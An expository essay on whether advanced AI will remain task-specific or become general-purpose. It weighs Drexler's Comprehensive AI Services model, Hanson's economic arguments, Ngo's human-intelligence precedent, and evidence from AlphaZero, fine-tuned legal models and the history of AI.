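# Will AI systems stay task-specific? Arguments from the history of design

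## What task-specific and general AI systems are

An AI system is task-specific, also called "narrow" or "specialised", if its builders made it for one task or a few closely related ones and it is of little use for anything else. A chess engine is the usual example. A general-purpose system can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. One chatbot can translate a letter, find the fault in a computer program and summarise a lease. For most of the history of AI, nearly every system that worked was narrow. Some forecasters take this record as a reason to expect advanced AI to be a collection of specialists. Others think human intelligence is the better precedent, or that the record reflects conditions that no longer hold.

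*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that will usually need some human reprogramming to perform as well again after a small change in its context or specification. A practical test of narrowness is therefore how much work it takes to move a system from one job to the next. This test is better than counting tasks, because anyone can make a chess engine look versatile by counting opening play and endgame play as two tasks.

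Most general-purpose systems today start from a foundation model, which a developer trains once on broad data and which the developer or others then adapt to many uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller body of data, such as a large set of radiological images, to suit it to a task. The developer pays for training once, but using the finished model also takes computing power, and this running cost (or "inference cost") recurs with every question. A large general model can therefore be cheap to adapt to a job but expensive to use for it.

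Generality comes in degrees. "Levels of AGI", a framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has only two classes of breadth, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) considered this too coarse for forecasting a system's impact and proposed a scale from 0 to 5. A level 1 system has mastered one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. Level 2 covers a set of related tasks, such as board games. Level 3 covers several domains that require different abilities, level 4 most human cognitive work, and level 5 all of it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that Morris and colleagues look for a minimum standard of performance across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at the number and variety of tasks mastered.

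Systems in the middle of such a scale are hard to label. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that kind to predict protein interactions or design certain peptides. But these tasks are related. AlphaFold 3 would probably be at level 2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

### Narrow at which level?

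The label also depends on whether one is classifying the learning method, the trained model, the product that people use, or all the systems that a company or an economy runs. Models and products are easy to confuse. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the cleanest case of a method and a model coming apart. Consider first what it replaced. Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016, scored a board position *s* with the formula

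*v*(*s*, *w*) = φ(*s*)ᵀ*w*

where φ(*s*) is a list of hand-made features such as pawn structure and king safety, and *w* is the list of their weights. The chess is in φ, and none of it is any use for Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, put a neural network in its place, (**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*), which takes in the board and returns a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. The program plays against itself, choosing moves by a search through possible continuations, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

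*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the game's result and **π** is the set of probabilities that the search gave the possible moves. Training moves the estimate towards *z* and the predicted move probabilities towards **π**, and the last term discourages very large parameters. No term refers to any particular game. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from one adjustment for the number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and the best shogi program after less than two.

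But they trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network AlphaZero trained for chess cannot play Go well. So the method is general, at least across board games with known rules, but each of the three players is as narrow as Stockfish. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report from a long-running Stanford study of the field, made the same distinction for AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo. People can therefore cite AlphaZero's algorithm as evidence for general AI, or its networks as evidence for specialisation, without getting the facts wrong.

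A language model fine-tuned for law is harder to classify as task-specific or general. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-7B*, continued training Mistral 7B, a small general model, on 30 billion tokens (word fragments) of legal text. They mixed in about 2% general text to limit "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities during new training. Later projects suggest that this forgetting is avoidable. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, adapted two open models to German law with questions and answers they had generated from the statutes. Each run took nine or ten hours on a single chip, and they saw no noticeable loss of general ability. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone even improved a model's general reasoning.

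The information company Thomson Reuters launched a model called Thomson in August 2026. Chen, Parker and colleagues call it "a new general-purpose frontier model" in their technical report, *Thomson*. They made it by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model (one anybody can download). Its legal scores rose, and its scores outside law also rose on average. Thomson Reuters describes it to customers as "purpose-built for professional work". Its first use is narrower than either description suggests, because it runs one document-review feature in CoCounsel Legal, a product that chooses among several models by task, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026).

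The two descriptions are compatible because the feature is task-specific but the model is not. The model can still write, do mathematics and hold a conversation about something other than tax. The label "fine-tuned for law" describes what a model is best at or sold for, not whether it is useful for other work.

The third awkward case is a chatbot that calls a chess engine. In *ChessAgine MCP*, a post on the chess site Lichess, a hobby developer describes an extension that gives Anthropic's chatbot Claude more than 25 chess tools, including Stockfish. The developer found that without the tools, Claude answered questions about the engine's evaluation with plausible but wrong analysis. With them, Stockfish calculates and Claude explains. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tested the same division of labour on 100 chess puzzles. Stockfish worked out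 the best moves against up to three replies at each turn, a language model described the result in prose, and language-model players followed the description. They played better with the description than without it, and usually better still with the engine's raw output, so the description lost some of the strategy. On their own, language models are much weaker players than engines because they cannot explore nearly as many continuations.

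Claude with ChessAgine is a general-purpose product that consists of a general model attached to a narrow program, which supplies nearly all of the chess strength. Whether this counts for or against specialisation depends on whether one considers the product the user talks to or the component that supplies the skill. The same question arises for collections of systems, as in Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model, where general capability belongs to a growing collection of AI services and no single system has all of it.

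### Breadth and autonomy

Generality is how many kinds of work a system can do, while autonomy is how much it does without a person directing it. The two vary separately, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that DeepMind's framework grades them on separate axes.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate real systems on both autonomy and generality, again from 0 to 5. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and only 2 for generality, because it drives in traffic with no human at the wheel but can't do anything else. ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, because it could discuss almost anything but needed a person to start each task and check the output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3 on both. Another of their examples, a medical AI that suggests diagnoses and leaves the decision to a physician, is low on both. The general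 systems in this set are old, and current ones act on their own for much longer. But autonomy and generality are still separate, so people might not stay in charge of each step even if AI systems remain narrow.

### What "dominant" can mean

People who argue about whether narrow or general AI systems will dominate often mean different things by "dominate". They may mean that one kind has more systems in operation, gets more use, receives more spending, or performs best. The answer can depend on which measure is used. For example, a bank might run two hundred small programs for spotting fraud and sorting documents, and one general assistant that accounts for most of its computing bill. Narrow systems would then dominate by number and the general one by spending.

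The number of AI systems of each kind is a different measure from how much they are used. Thomson is one of several models in CoCounsel, but Joel Hron, chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, told LawNext that he expects it to take "a bigger and bigger share of the tokens". Performance is another measure, and the best system changes with the task. In chess, the engines won so thoroughly that the World Computer Chess Championship closed in 2024, on the grounds that stronger engines had no further research value. Their success doesn't show whether task-specific or general systems have more users. A forecast that AI will stay specialised needs to name its measure, because it could be right about the number of systems and wrong about the money spent on them.

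### From the General Problem Solver to GPT-3

The field took shape at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its early aim was generality. One of its first big efforts was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not apply the operation yet, it added the goal of reaching a state where it could, and ran the same procedure on that goal. To move the largest disc in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, it first had to work on the goal of clearing away the smaller discs.

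GPS kept its problem-solving strategy separate from its knowledge of any particular problem, which was new, but it failed on large problems. If every step allows *b* choices, there are *b*^*d* possible sequences of *d* steps. Chess offers about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead, counting both sides, means about 1.8 billion lines of play. Only good advice about what to try first keeps such a search small, and GPS's advice came from a table of differences and operations that a person had written for the problem at hand. People could write that table for puzzles and logic exercises, but GPS never solved a real-world problem.

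Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, concluded that the missing ingredient was knowledge. He had worked on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Once the program had the chemistry, it needed little reasoning beyond simple if-then inference and an orderly search. You On AI Field Guide's *The Knowledge Principle* gives the slogan as "in the knowledge lies the power". Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) described a new kind of specialist, the knowledge engineer, who draws out what experts know and puts it into a program. The resulting programs were called expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986) defined them as programs that apply "substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise" to solving problems.

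This reliance on knowledge made the programs narrow. A program built on knowledge of mass spectra could do nothing about blood infections until somebody wrote down the relevant medical knowledge. Writing it down was slow, and Feigenbaum's paper had already listed acquiring knowledge among the important technical problems. By 1986, Bobrow and colleagues were complaining of unrealistic expectations.

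IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, was still largely built in this style. It combined an enormous search with features and rules that people had tuned for chess, and adapting such a program to another problem took a lot of human effort. Machine learning removed much of the need to write rules by hand, because programs could learn from examples that people had labelled or from rewards for good results. AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five.

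Learning did not make the systems general, though, because the labels or reward used in training defined a single task, such as labelling X-rays or winning at Go. Each new task needed its own labels or reward, usually from a human programmer, and the trained system was fitted to that task.

Pretraining loosened this tie. A network can be trained to predict a word hidden from a sentence, and because the hidden word is the correct answer, nobody has to label the text. The transformer, a 2017 network design that relates words far apart in a passage, made such training work at large scale. Predicting text well requires some knowledge of its subject, and text on the internet covers nearly every subject. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had only learned to continue text, yet users could get it to translate, answer questions or write code by describing the task and sometimes giving a few examples.

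The shift was not obvious at the time. In September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3's release and fourteen months before ChatGPT's, the AI100 panel still classed all state-of-the-art applications as narrow. The panel saw transformers as a promising route to generality, partly because they gave excellent results on single tasks after a little fine-tuning.

Cost also gives a company that wants a task-specific system good reason to start from someone else's general one. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the final training run for Thomson cost under $450,000 and the whole project about $40 million.

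Published definitions of AI models have changed with the technology. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and a manual review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The definitions it found from 2016 to 2020 typically describe an AI model as a statistical tool for a specific task; one from 2016 uses the phrase "non-deterministic statistical approximations". The term "foundation model" appeared in 2021 and introduced the idea of one pretrained model that people adapt to many tasks. By 2023 the term "general-purpose" was entering law, and the European Union's AI Act now covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

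This is weaker evidence about AI itself than it looks. Sun and colleagues left out papers on particular applications such as medical diagnosis, where one would expect task-specific definitions to survive, and their account of the early years relies on very few texts. They also argue that the definitions followed changes in the technology. The study is a good record of what people came to mean by "AI model", but it does not count the systems in use.

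As of December 2026, the most capable AI systems are general-purpose. They write software, answer legal and scientific questions, and use other programs as tools. Companies such as Thomson Reuters train downloadable ones further for their own fields. Task-specific systems are also still in use. Stockfish plays chess far better than the language models that explain its moves, and Waymo's software is built only to drive cars.

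## The case for continued specialisation from the history of technology

The technology precedent is the argument that advanced AI will resemble earlier technologies, which grew as people developed more and more specialised products. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, makes this argument most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report sets out his Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model, in which a service is anything an AI system does for a person or another system, such as translating a page or planning a car's route.

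Early writers on advanced AI had only rudimentary systems to look at, so they extrapolated from human thinking. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that people should rethink the subject in the light of the many advanced systems that now exist. His argument runs through several of the report's forty sections. In order, it goes like this:

1. Technologies advance through research and development, in which people turn general principles into many products, each fitted to a particular function.
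2. AI up to 2019 advanced in this way and gave people separate systems for separate tasks.
3. The forces that made those products specialised will still operate when AI is far more capable. Division of labour pays, optimising a system for one task removes what the task does not need, and engineers build complex things out of components.
4. So general capability will come from a growing set of services, including the service of developing new services.

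Drexler argues that AI can become general without any one system containing all the ability. He intends the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) to be equivalent to the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). A complete set of services could do whatever a single general system could, and one of them could be a chat interface that passes each request to the right specialised service.

### Engineering and evolution

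Drexler's description of AI was accurate when he wrote it. Companies mostly deployed AI for tasks like translation, image recognition, speech recognition and search. Even within vision, developers used different kinds of network to recognise faces, classify pictures and divide a scene into objects. A self-driving car combined separate services for perception, planning and guidance into what looked from outside like one system.

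Drexler argues that so many people expected advanced AI to be a single broad mind because they were thinking of animals. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a sympathetic reader, calls a "deep rejection of anthropomorphism" one cornerstone of his thinking. An animal needs general life skills because it has to feed itself, avoid predators and raise its young with one brain, and natural selection works on how well the whole animal reproduces. Developers, by contrast, judge a program by how well it does the job they built it for. Programs can also share what they learn more easily than people, who learn mostly from individual experience and pass on knowledge slowly, by teaching. A company can pool the experience of *N* cars, gather a given amount of driving in 1/*N* of the time, and copy the result into every car.

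These differences show that software doesn't need an animal's breadth, but breadth may still be worth developing. Critics reply that human beings are still the only known example of general intelligence. Drexler needs the forces in the third step to show that breadth is unlikely and not just optional.

### Optimisation and task focus

The first of these forces is optimisation. Engineers who improve a vehicle for one purpose give up whatever that purpose doesn't require, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus can't match a race car's speed. Drexler expects the same of AI. In his view, an efficient translation system will never plan a route, because route planning would use resources without improving the translations.

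Drexler gives no formula, but the reasoning is easy to write as one. Suppose developers choose a system *s* to maximise

*V*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

where *V* is the value of its performance on the task and *C* is the cost of building and running it. Adding some capability changes these by Δ*V* and Δ*C*, and is worth doing only if Δ*V* > Δ*C*. For a capability that has nothing to do with the task, Δ*V* is zero, so developers will leave it out whenever Δ*C* is above zero. The harder they optimise, the more reliably they leave it out. This reverses a common worry in AI safety, that stronger optimisation gives a system wider powers. Drexler remarks that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

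The argument is sound if the task has clear limits and each unneeded capability takes up resources of its own. The second condition holds for vehicles, where every seat adds weight, but it is doubtful for neural networks. If a network learns route planning and translation from the same training, leaving one out may save little, and removing it afterwards may take extra work.

### Building from components

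In 2019 the obvious challenge to building systems from separate components was end-to-end training, in which a single network learns a whole job from input to output without anyone designing the stages in between. It had brought surprising advances in games and simulated walking. If it worked for everything, developers might end up with one undivided system with very broad abilities.

Drexler replied that a general system has many jobs, each with its own inputs and outputs. He asked what it would mean to train one end to end, and what single objective would suit a system that holds conversations, drives cars and does AI research. Researchers had found it hard to get transfer (improvement on one task from training on others) even among similar games. Drexler thought it more promising to train a system to call on separate resources for vehicle dynamics, interpreting the scene, predicting what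 people will do, and chatting with the passengers.

Drexler also thought that such a system would cope better with the unexpected. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a network trained only on driving may handle it badly. But they often chase balls in playgrounds, and a component that had learned about people in many settings could supply what the driving data lacked. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics might do better to consult one built for mathematics than to discover the mathematics itself. He considered reusing components this way a powerful form of transfer.

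The part of the argument about training has held up least well. Predicting text turned out to be a single objective that covers a great many jobs, with text as both input and output. The playground example also supports specialisation less than it appears to, since a component that understands people in every setting is already rather broad. The case for components also depends on whether complex jobs can be divided into clearly separate parts, which critics such as Richard Ngo have disputed.

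### Broad knowledge in a narrow service

A narrow system can still contain a great deal of knowledge. Drexler's example is machine translation. A translator only turns text into text, but to do this well for any text, it needs some knowledge of chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook and some grasp of human motives to translate a novel. Google's 2016 translation system learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs and came close to the quality of average human translators. Drexler expected developers to keep adding knowledge of the world to such systems, while the task would still be to translate a given passage and then stop.

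Google's next step fits the case for specialisation less well. Its researchers trained one model on twelve language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, the same number as a model for a single pair, yet it came reasonably close to the best single-pair models because the tasks had so much in common. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network whatever the language.

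A later Google design divided 137 billion parameters among many "experts", sub-networks that came to specialise in different kinds of syntax and meaning. Drexler rightly counts this as division of labour. But Google trained the experts together as parts of one model, so division of labour need not produce separate products.

The practical test of narrowness is how much work it takes to move a system to another job. By that test, an ideal translation system might not be very narrow, because it would already have most of the knowledge that a legal assistant or a chemistry tutor needs. Its training objective confines it to translation, and its developers could change that objective.

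### Covering the space of tasks

Drexler explains how many services could add up to general intelligence by picturing all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile that covers some region. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap marks a service that nobody has developed yet.

He suggests that engineers could build this quite literally. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and molecules as lists of numbers, or vectors, such that similar things get similar vectors. A dispatcher could represent a new task as a vector **q** and each available service as a vector **k**ᵢ, then compare them by the cosine of the angle between them:

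cos(**q**, **k**ᵢ) = **q** · **k**ᵢ / (‖**q**‖ ‖**k**ᵢ‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are random vectors in a space of many dimensions. The dispatcher sends the task to the service with the highest score. Such a search takes little compute even at a large scale. One algorithm of the time could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

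When no existing service can do a task, the task goes to a slower service that trains a new system to do it. That service is backed by others that do AI research and can look for new designs or training methods. The first user has to wait and somebody has to pay for the training, but later users get a finished product. This is how the set of services is supposed to become comprehensive without anyone building a system that can do everything.

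Drexler argues that when tasks are matched well to services, developers have less need to broaden each model. That is plausible, but his account allows services to be "both narrow and broad" and sets no limit on how broad one can become. If a single service grew to cover most tasks, his account of general intelligence as a set of services would still be true, but it would no longer be a reason to expect specialised systems.

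### Forecast or recommendation?

Drexler says openly that his model is both descriptive and prescriptive. His claims about how research and development works, and about AI up to 2019, are descriptions that readers can check against the record. His claim that the same forces will persist is a forecast. In his conclusion, he both predicts that general capability will come from services and urges developers to build it that way, because separate components are easier to test and monitor than one opaque agent. He calls it fortunate that the prediction and the recommendation coincide, since people adopt a safety strategy more readily when it fits the direction the field is already taking.

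In the argument from optimisation, the prediction that AI systems will be narrow is hard to separate from the advice to make them so. Drexler points out that developers can deliberately penalise computation at more than its market price, to remove planning that has nothing to do with the task. Such a system is narrow because someone put safety first, so one cannot infer from it what a competitor who ignores the advice will build.

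Much of Drexler's report is also about autonomy rather than breadth. His main target is a self-modifying agent with far-reaching goals of its own, and several of his arguments against it do not apply to a general-purpose model that answers questions and stops. He thought somebody would probably build such an agent unless others actively prevented it, but that the world would already have very capable AI services by then.

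### General building blocks

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and early critic of the report, reads CAIS as implying poor returns to systems that do every task but good returns to general building blocks. For a hospital that wants a system only for operations, a machine designed for surgery is a better choice than one with a broad understanding of the world. However, the designers of the surgical system may well use very general methods. Google Translate, for example, did better with general neural networks than with the older, more specialised programs that worked out a sentence's grammar before translating it.

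The success of a general learning method is not evidence against CAIS. CAIS requires such methods, because automated research is supposed to improve the building blocks and, through them, every service. Shah inferred from CAIS that more general designs would fairly soon replace any breakthrough that relied on tricks specific to one field. AlphaZero fits this view, since it used one algorithm to train a separate narrow player for each game.

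The distinction worked well for the AI of 2019 but is harder to apply to a foundation model, which is a building block for other people's products and can also do many unrelated tasks without modification. Shah did not share Drexler's conclusion. He expected collections of services to come first and more integrated systems to overtake them, task by task, as data and computing power grew.

### Hanson on the cost of generality

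Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had used economic reasoning to reach a similar view more than twenty years earlier. In *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (Hanson, 1997), written three days after Deep Blue won its chess match, he observed that a fairly focused system built by standard software engineering had once again passed a milestone that people had long expected of AI. He had no doubt that software as general as a human being would one day be possible, but he asked how long the balance of costs and benefits would delay it.

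Hanson thought the benefits of general software were smaller than they seemed, because people already had plenty of general intelligence that went unused. People can learn many different things, yet many spend all day on one narrow task. He also thought the disadvantages were large, because general software runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain, and somebody would have to write down the huge amount of common sense that people rely on. He therefore expected people to keep the most general reasoning and computers to take the routine work, with the boundary between them moving slowly.

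Pretraining has removed the need to write down common sense, though a large general model still costs more to run than a small program. Hanson's point about benefits has also weakened, because people's spare general ability is of little use to a company that would have to hire and pay them if a general model can do the same work for less.

*How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson's 2019 response to Drexler, distinguishes "lumpy" innovation from "lumpy" tasks. Innovation is lumpy if progress depends on a few big discoveries rather than many small ones. Tasks are lumpy if one system can do a large group of them much more efficiently than separate systems could. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, so no single AI project was likely to leap ahead of the world. In *AI Impacts' Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave this as a reason to expect plenty of warning before human-level AI.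 He took Drexler to be making a similar argument about tasks.

A company can combine hundreds of small improvements in a single general model, so small innovations do not have to lead to specialised systems. The size of innovations bears more on whether one developer can get far ahead of the others than on how broad the systems are.

Hanson uses the economics of the firm to judge how wide a range of tasks an AI system will handle. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, but most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm does better to make something itself when the work must be tightly coordinated with its central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise it usually does better to buy, and smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson sees the same mistake in new programmers who overestimate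 how easy it is to build a large system without much structure. He accuses many people who worry about AI risk of treating past patterns in software and business as irrelevant. He says that even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope will need a lot more.

The economics of firms is a useful way to think about the problem, but its prediction depends on the task. It predicts specialised AI where tasks need little coordination and one system can easily specify what another should do. It favours one large system where tasks draw on the same knowledge, or where a request takes as much understanding to phrase as to carry out. We can't tell from the history of firms which of these cases describes most cognitive work.

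### Drexler's revisions after large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract model still fitted, but conceded that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that combining every ability in one system would add complexity for little benefit. He wrote that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

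In his defence, Drexler argued that people still adapt general models to particular jobs, by fine-tuning them or just giving them instructions, and that this makes the models cheaper and more reliable. On this view, generality makes specialisation easier. This is a real change from 2019, when he expected developers to get breadth by combining narrow parts. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, by Matthew Barnett, identifies the neglect of foundation models as the main problem with Drexler's 2019 report.

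Drexler went further in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a June 2025 essay in his newsletter that treats generality itself as a specialised role. He argues that knowledge has a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised fields. He proposes that a large model should understand the request, keep track of the context and delegate to smaller models that supply depth in each field.

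The economic part of the essay rests on a simple calculation. The computing needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters *N* times the number of tokens *D* it learns from. Developers get the best results by raising *D* in proportion to *N*, so

training cost ∝ *N* × *D* ∝ *N*²

The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would therefore pay for (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion, or (500/5)² = 10,000 models with 5 billion. Together, the 10,000 small models have 100 times as many parameters as the large one, and each can do up to 100 times as much work as the large one for the same running cost.

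Drexler notes that this counts only computing. Data is a problem too. Each 5-billion-parameter model would be trained on a hundredth as much text as the large one, but 10,000 of them would need 100 times as much in total. Either their developers find that much good material on specialised subjects, or the models are trained on overlapping text and store much of the same knowledge. Every model needs grammar and some common sense, so the whole collection must hold well under 100 times as much knowledge as the large model.

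Developers have put a lot into large general models, even though specialised ones seem to be better value. Drexler's explanation is that getting the right expertise and coordinating the work are difficult. The people who know what makes a good cardiology model work in hospitals, while AI companies concentrate on skills they can judge for themselves, above all programming. Scaling up general models was easier, and it proved "unexpectedly powerful". He expects AI assistants to reduce both difficulties by helping specialists build models and then directing those models. He may be right, but better general models may also do more of the cardiology themselves.

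Drexler's clearest example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The tools are narrow but the model directing them is general, much as with Claude and its chess engine. The evidence for a wider shift is weaker. The essay's account of how such systems are spreading in industry relies on a summary that Claude made from another AI system's research report. Drexler published the summary unchecked and warned readers not to cite its details as facts.

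By around the turn of 2026, Drexler thought events were supporting his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays, he writes that compound systems, which have several components, "have become dominant". He describes the state of the art as a pool of resources, with diverse models in thousands of roles and configurations. But a general system can fill a specialised role. A company can have one general model draft a plan, a second copy criticise it and a third carry it out, giving each different instructions. The labour is then divided as Drexler describes, although each copy could do the others' jobs.

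## The case for general systems from human intelligence and general learning methods

The human precedent is the argument that advanced AI will resemble humans, the only known example of general intelligence. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this argument to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He argues that because humans are a species of individuals who each pursue open-ended goals, it makes sense to expect artificial general intelligence to be similar. He offers this as a "basic prior", a starting estimate that more specific evidence can change.

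Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that specialised services would come first. He thought they might replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. For example, a program could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do. He disagreed with Drexler mostly about what would come after that.

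The human precedent combines breadth and autonomy, because people are general and also act on their own goals. Ngo was mainly worried about the goals, but someone can accept humans as a precedent for general AI systems and still reject them as a precedent for autonomous ones.

Ngo adds that the precedent is stronger if AI progress comes mostly from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, as evolution's did, rather than from principled design. An engineer who understands a job can build only the parts it needs, as with Drexler's race cars. Evolution kept whatever worked, without such a plan, and produced a human brain that can also do many things that didn't help our ancestors survive or reproduce, such as organic chemistry.

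Modern training meets this condition in part. An algorithm, not a person, sets the billions of parameters in a large neural network, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the error. But developers choose the data and the measure of error, and the search is much more efficient than mutation and selection. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. A search so much more efficient than evolution might also produce a different kind of result.

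### Shared faculties and quick learning

Ngo's next argument depends less on precedent. People use most of the same cognitive faculties for most of the tasks they can do. For example, a lawyer reading a contract and a mechanic tracing a fault both need memory, language and some understanding of cause and effect. Ngo argues that if AI services turn out to need similar faculties to one another, unifying them would probably be more efficient.

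A simple sum shows the possible saving. Suppose *n* services all need common faculties that cost *F* to develop, and service *i* also needs special skills that cost *s*ᵢ. Developing them separately costs

*nF* + *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ

while a system that has the faculties only once costs *F* + *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ. The saving is (*n* − 1)*F*.

This argument gives good reason to expect a common foundation, but it doesn't rule out specialised products built on top of it. Software is easy to copy, so a developer could build the common faculties once, copy them into *n* separate services and save the same amount.

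Quick learning is a stronger argument for a single system. People pick up new tasks quickly, and Ngo points out that an AI that could do the same would not need retraining for each one. *How Lumpy AI Services?* describes Drexler's model as treating competence at a task and learning to become competent as separate services. An employee who moves from invoices to complaints both learns the new task and performs it. Ngo thinks that a system with this ability is no longer a service in Drexler's sense, since its original task no longer limits what it can do.

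He wrote this more than a year before GPT-3, which could learn a new task from a user's instructions. This learning is quick but limited, because GPT-3's parameters don't change and it keeps nothing from the conversation afterwards. It still removed much of the need for the retraining that Drexler's model assumed.

Ngo sees a similar problem with the dispatcher, the service that combines other services to do unfamiliar tasks, because it would seem to need a broad understanding of the world. He guesses that Drexler would propose building the dispatcher from bounded services too. That works only if complex tasks can be divided well into smaller ones, and Ngo doubts that many can.

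### How general are the faculties?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much people use the same faculties for different tasks. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on some mental tests usually do well on others. According to *A Modular Mind*, a single statistical factor, *g*, accounts for about 40% of the variation in human performance, and studies of mice found a similar factor that accounts for 23–44%. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes similar results for most bird species that researchers have tested, though not for song sparrows.

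These results fit Ngo's argument but only weakly support it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one member is. People with long arms tend to have long legs, even though arms and legs are separate body parts. Separate mental abilities could likewise correlate because good health improves many of them at once.

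Some evolutionary psychologists think that the abilities are separate. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who compare the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". One argument for this view is that a purely general mechanism would have to evaluate every conceivable action and would never finish. The General Problem Solver failed for much the same reason.

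*Darwin in Mind* replies that animals plainly have some general mechanisms, and gives the example of the Rescorla–Wagner rule for learning which events predict which others. In its usual form the rule is

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

where *V* is the strength of the association between a signal and an outcome, and Δ*V* is how much one experience changes it. The strongest association the outcome can support is *λ*, Σ*V* is the combined prediction from all the signals present, and *α* and *β* set the speed of learning. The animal learns most when the outcome surprises it most. This rule has helped to explain foraging in honeybees, avoidance in goldfish and reasoning in people. Like the formula for training AlphaZero, it has no term for any particular task.

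Evolution may well produce both specialised and general abilities. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* presents the argument that specialised modules evolve for situations that recur, such as winters that kill birds that store food badly, but can't evolve for innovation, which by definition deals with new problems. By analogy, one would expect specialised AI for repetitive work and general AI for work that keeps changing. Even if the mind consists of a thousand modules, they all belong to one person, who can both practise law and cook.

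### The bitter lesson

Drexler and Hanson treated the history of AI largely as a record of products, while Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, treated it as a record of methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years, general methods that make use of more computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. Adding human knowledge helps over the length of a typical research project, when computing power hardly changes. Over a slightly longer time, far more computing power becomes available, and the built-in knowledge makes the extra power harder to use.

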